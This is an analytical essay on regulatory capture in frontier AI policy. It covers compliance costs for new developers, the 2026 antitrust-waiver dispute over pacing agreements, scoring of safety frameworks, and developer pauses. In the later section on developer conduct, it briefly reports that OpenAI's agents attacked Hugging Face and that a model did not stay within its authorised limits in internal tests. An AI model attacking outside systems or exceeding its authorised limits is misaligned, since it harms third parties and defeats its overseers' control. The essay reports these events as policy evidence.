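A second conflict is between established developers and new ones, and a rule's strictness alone does not determine which side it favors. Much of the cost of complying with a rule barely changes with the size of the company. Suppose an annual audit, a small safety team and the required reports cost $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Such a rule could burden the smaller company heavily even if the audit found nothing useful, so a rule can be too expensive for a newcomer even when it is too weak to protect the public.

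The economist Bruce Yandle called the alliances that such rules produce "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Amodei's plan and argues that here the Baptist and the bootlegger are the same person. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators inside the company and wants governments to require them of its competitors, who would then share a cost that Anthropic now bears alone.

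A sincere safety advocate isn't wrong just because an ally profits. If evaluators inside a company catch dangerous behaviour, the public benefits whether or not Anthropic does too. But the alliance is a reason to look closely at details that matter to Anthropic and not to safety, such as who may act as an evaluator and how much a small developer has to pay for one.

Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. One expert said that developers were not yet trying to build barriers because they had not found a way to make money from their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Another expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.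 This is still a good argument about companies that train frontier models from scratch, but it does not apply to a small company that adapts an open-weight model for a few million dollars.

Safety rules could hurt open-weight developers most. A developer that publishes its model cannot withdraw it or watch how people use it, so a rule that required either would effectively ban open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such restrictions to an approval process that makers of patented drugs designed so that no generic drug could pass. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that expensive rules would destroy new companies. Neither article measures the cost of any rule. The comparison with generics is also imperfect because a generic drug copies one that regulators have already found safe, whereas people can remove an open-weight model's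 safeguards after downloading it.

Legislators can reduce this conflict without weakening the rule. California's SB 53, for example, exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. A public laboratory could also run the tests for free, so that new companies could meet the same strict standard at very little cost. A large developer would have reason to object to these measures if it wanted fewer competitors, but not if it wanted safer models.

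### Which harms count

Developers and the public can also disagree about which harms the rules should cover. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A model that passed all four tests could still discriminate against job applicants or put people out of work. Anthropic proposed wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net to address job losses, but the government would be responsible for these measures, while developers would be responsible for the tests.

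There is a reasonable case for a short list. The four risks could kill many people or be impossible to reverse, and an agency with few specialists may do better to test for these than to test for everything badly. A short list also suits developers, who would have to change products they already sell to remove bias or respect copyright, and would bear very little of the harm if they did nothing. But the listed risks are not necessarily the ones that cost developers the least to address, since testing for loss of control could stop a developer from releasing its most valuable model.

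Experts raised agenda-setting, or influence over what policymakers discuss, in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more often than any other channel of influence.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for industry figures | 7 |
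| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Delaying or disrupting procedures | 1 |

The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most. The table may have helped them recall some channels and reduced the number they thought of themselves. The counts also measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much effect it had.

The experts' examples are more informative than the ranking. One said that companies hold workshops for officials and use them to define the main risks of AI. Another, who studies AI ethics, said that attention to text and image generation lets police and military uses go unnoticed. The same expert described companies treating diversity in generated pictures as the main measure of fairness, although it captures only a small part of the problem. A company can fully satisfy such a measure while doing little to reduce the harm.

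It is hard to say which list of harms would best serve the public, because the experts interviewed did not agree on what AI regulation is for. They named 14 different goals, and while preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, no other goal came up in even half of them. A committee of engineers has no special authority to choose among goals such as innovation, privacy and fairness, so industry's expertise matters least in this part of drafting.

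### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

All of these conflicts came up in September 2026, when Amodei asked the American government to let competitors cooperate more closely. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without any of them losing its commercial position.

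He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult. The government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

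Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already argued that the possibility of an antitrust case could discourage developers from working together on safety, even where they would probably win. In 2024, Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what was allowed, a much smaller request than a waiver. Felstead proposed either new legislation, modelled on existing laws for joint research, or clearer guidance from regulators.

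Felstead's list of ways to collaborate shows why people on both sides could be arguing about different things. Developers could test one another's models, report accidents to one another, share computing power for safety work, write technical standards, or agree to stop development if a model crossed a danger threshold. Customers lose nothing when developers test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but they do lose something, at least for a while, when developers agree to stop development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation, and that the existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

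OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three leading companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety, as Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested. Other experts pointed out that American regulators had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. These statements weaken the case for any waiver that also covers testing and accident reports, but they do not contradict Amodei's if he needed the waiver only for limits on pace.

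Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who had accused the leading labs of forming a cartel, objected to a few "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies and so has its own reasons to oppose rules it did not write, but the objection does not depend on its motives. If a small developer learns of a standard only after its largest rivals have settled it, the developer cannot point out that a cheaper test would work as well.

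Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He did not name Anthropic. His point about the combination is a good one, because having both could let established developers keep newcomers out and stop competing among themselves. With only the exemption, a newcomer could still take customers from a group that had agreed to slow down, and with only the regulation, the established companies would still have to compete with one another.

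The companies may also have wanted more than Amodei's essay suggested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant an attempt to keep competitors out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among members of Congress. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

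Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding rules. If Congress limited the pace of every frontier developer, the companies would not need an agreement with each other, or a waiver to make one. Amodei partly agrees. In his September essay, as quoted by The American Conservative, he calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, because it also reaches those that refuse to cooperate. His November essay proposes legislation with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how far AI may automate its own development, and a slower pace overall.

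Even a binding limit would affect companies differently. If every developer has to slow down by the same amount, the leader gives up some speed but becomes harder to overtake. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A limit may still be a good idea, but because it can favor the leader, somebody else should choose when it starts and how it measures progress.

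The dispute soon reached the courts. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. They allege, based on the companies' public statements, that the companies agreed to slow AI down. To win, they would have to show an actual agreement, and several executives liking the same essay would not be enough. But the case illustrates Felstead's worry, since a company's lawyers may now advise it to say less in public about safety cooperation.

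The most defensible policy seems to be something between granting a waiver and doing nothing. Developers can already do a good deal of joint testing and accident reporting, and guidance from regulators could remove much of the remaining doubt. Limits on pace are different because customers and entrants lose something, so a public body should either impose the limit itself or approve a specific written agreement that expires on a fixed date. Companies in such an agreement should also have to show that they are using the time for safety work, since they could otherwise benefit from reduced competition without making anything safer.

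### What developers promise

Developers' safety frameworks are one way to check how far they are willing to bind themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria to give each company an overall percentage.

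Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The ranking fits two explanations of the September dispute equally well. Anthropic might want common rules because it takes safety more seriously than its rivals, or because it would have to change less. Cohere might object because the rules would favour incumbents, or because it would have to change the most.

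Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. An industry body could therefore achieve a large improvement by requiring every member to do what at least one company has already promised to do, though members would still earn little more than half of the possible points. This resembles the illustrative model, in which the joint body does much better than a lone developer but still falls short.

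On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the median company scored 20 percent, while a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75 percent. Companies could close much of that gap immediately by copying one another. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where combining the best practices would yield only 39 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

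Vague wording was common. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". This matters more now that California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, because a promise to consider something is hard to break. Several frameworks also measured a model's danger relative to competitors' models, so these companies could all become less careful together without violating their frameworks.

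The scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues had to use judgment in scoring, and one of them had helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria. They also accept that low scores may be natural for a young industry. Aviation has had decades to learn from accidents, and an AI company that promised exact limits for dangers nobody can yet measure might be claiming to know more than it does.

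Some promises have also weakened. Stelling and colleagues found weaker commitments in several revised frameworks and noted that companies did not always explain why. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

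One would expect this change from a company in a prisoner's dilemma. If Anthropic paused alone, it would lose its position, and a less careful rival might build the dangerous model anyway. So the removal is compatible with a sincere wish for safety, and even supports Amodei's argument that developers need to slow down together. It also shows how little the public can rely on a voluntary pledge, since the company that scored highest on its written commitments withdrew one of the most important ones when competition made it hard to keep.

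### What developers do when safety costs them money

Developers' conduct later in 2026 looks better than their documents. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused some training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later version, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic, quotes a statement by Amodei that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

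These decisions are evidence that developers do not treat safety only as advertising, since a company that holds back a finished model gives up sales while its rivals keep selling. But a company that cared only about profit would also have slowed down after the July attack. In the illustrative model, a developer that discovers its systems are more dangerous than it thought has a reason to spend more, because the harm, of which it bears 4 percent, has become more likely. The pauses show that the two interests overlap, but not that developers will go as far as the public would want.

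OpenAI's first pauses came after a victim had made an attack public, when customers and officials were watching. A pause that nobody had asked for, over a danger that nobody outside the company had noticed, would be better evidence of concern for the public. The shelved release comes closer, since the company found the fault in its own tests, but journalists and regulators were already paying close attention by then.

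Outsiders also cannot judge how much developers give up in most of these decisions. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he is describing his own company. A six-week delay could be a serious sacrifice, or the engineers could have needed the time anyway. The blogger thezvi, who wants stronger action on safety, concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

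Spending can be ambiguous as well. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The sum suggests that Anthropic wants more than the appearance of oversight, but it also creates the paid auditor's problem on a larger scale. Whether the arrangement protects anyone depends on facts other than the price, such as whether Accenture may publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes.

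Anthropic removed its written pledge to pause and later delayed a model anyway, so whether a developer has made a written promise seems to be a poor guide to what it will do. A discretionary pause is still less useful to the public than a rule, because the developer decides when to start and end it, and people worry most about the case in which the developer would rather not pause.

### Telling capture from expertise

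Capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, does not require bad intentions. An engineer who sincerely believes that a test is useless can still contribute to capture if she is wrong and the committee cannot find out. Investigators therefore learn more from checking a company's claims than from guessing at its motives.

Suppose a developer tells a drafting committee that a proposed test for deception produces too many false alarms, and the committee drops the test. The table lists evidence that would help explain what happened.

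| Evidence | Suggests expertise | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the objection | An evaluator with no ties to the developer finds the same false alarms | Only the developer's unpublished data support it |
| The developer's next step | It offers a better test for the same danger | It offers nothing, and the danger disappears from the draft |
| Its other proposals | Some would delay its own models or cost it money | Each one saves it money or requires what it already does |
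| Companies in different positions | Open-weight developers and entrants agree | Only companies that would save money agree |
| Private lobbying | It makes the same argument to governments in private | It asks governments in private for something weaker |

Several rows that point the same way would be more convincing than any single row, which can't settle the matter alone. For example, a developer may have to keep data secret because the data describe how to build a weapon, and entrants might support a developer's objection because they would save money too.

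Amodei's proposals have mixed results on this list. A limit on automated AI development would bind Anthropic at least as much as most of its rivals, since Anthropic is among the companies closest to such automation. A company looking only for lighter duties would not suggest such a limit. But Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators when its chief executive asked Congress to require them of everyone. OpenAI's view that safety talks need no waiver is some evidence that it was not acting only in its own interest, because it would have benefited from one.

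Committees could record who proposed each change and the reason they gave, and publish the record when the standard takes effect. Without such a record, researchers cannot tell whether industry caused a change, such as the one to how the European code treats discrimination.

Evidence about motives and procedure does not show whether the public lost anything. To find out, a public laboratory could run the tests that a committee rejects on models after release. If the rejected deception test raised false alarms and missed nothing that the adopted tests caught, the developer was right to object. If it found real faults that the adopted tests had missed, the committee made a mistake that harmed the public, and the record of who asked for the change would show whether industry had led the committee to make it.
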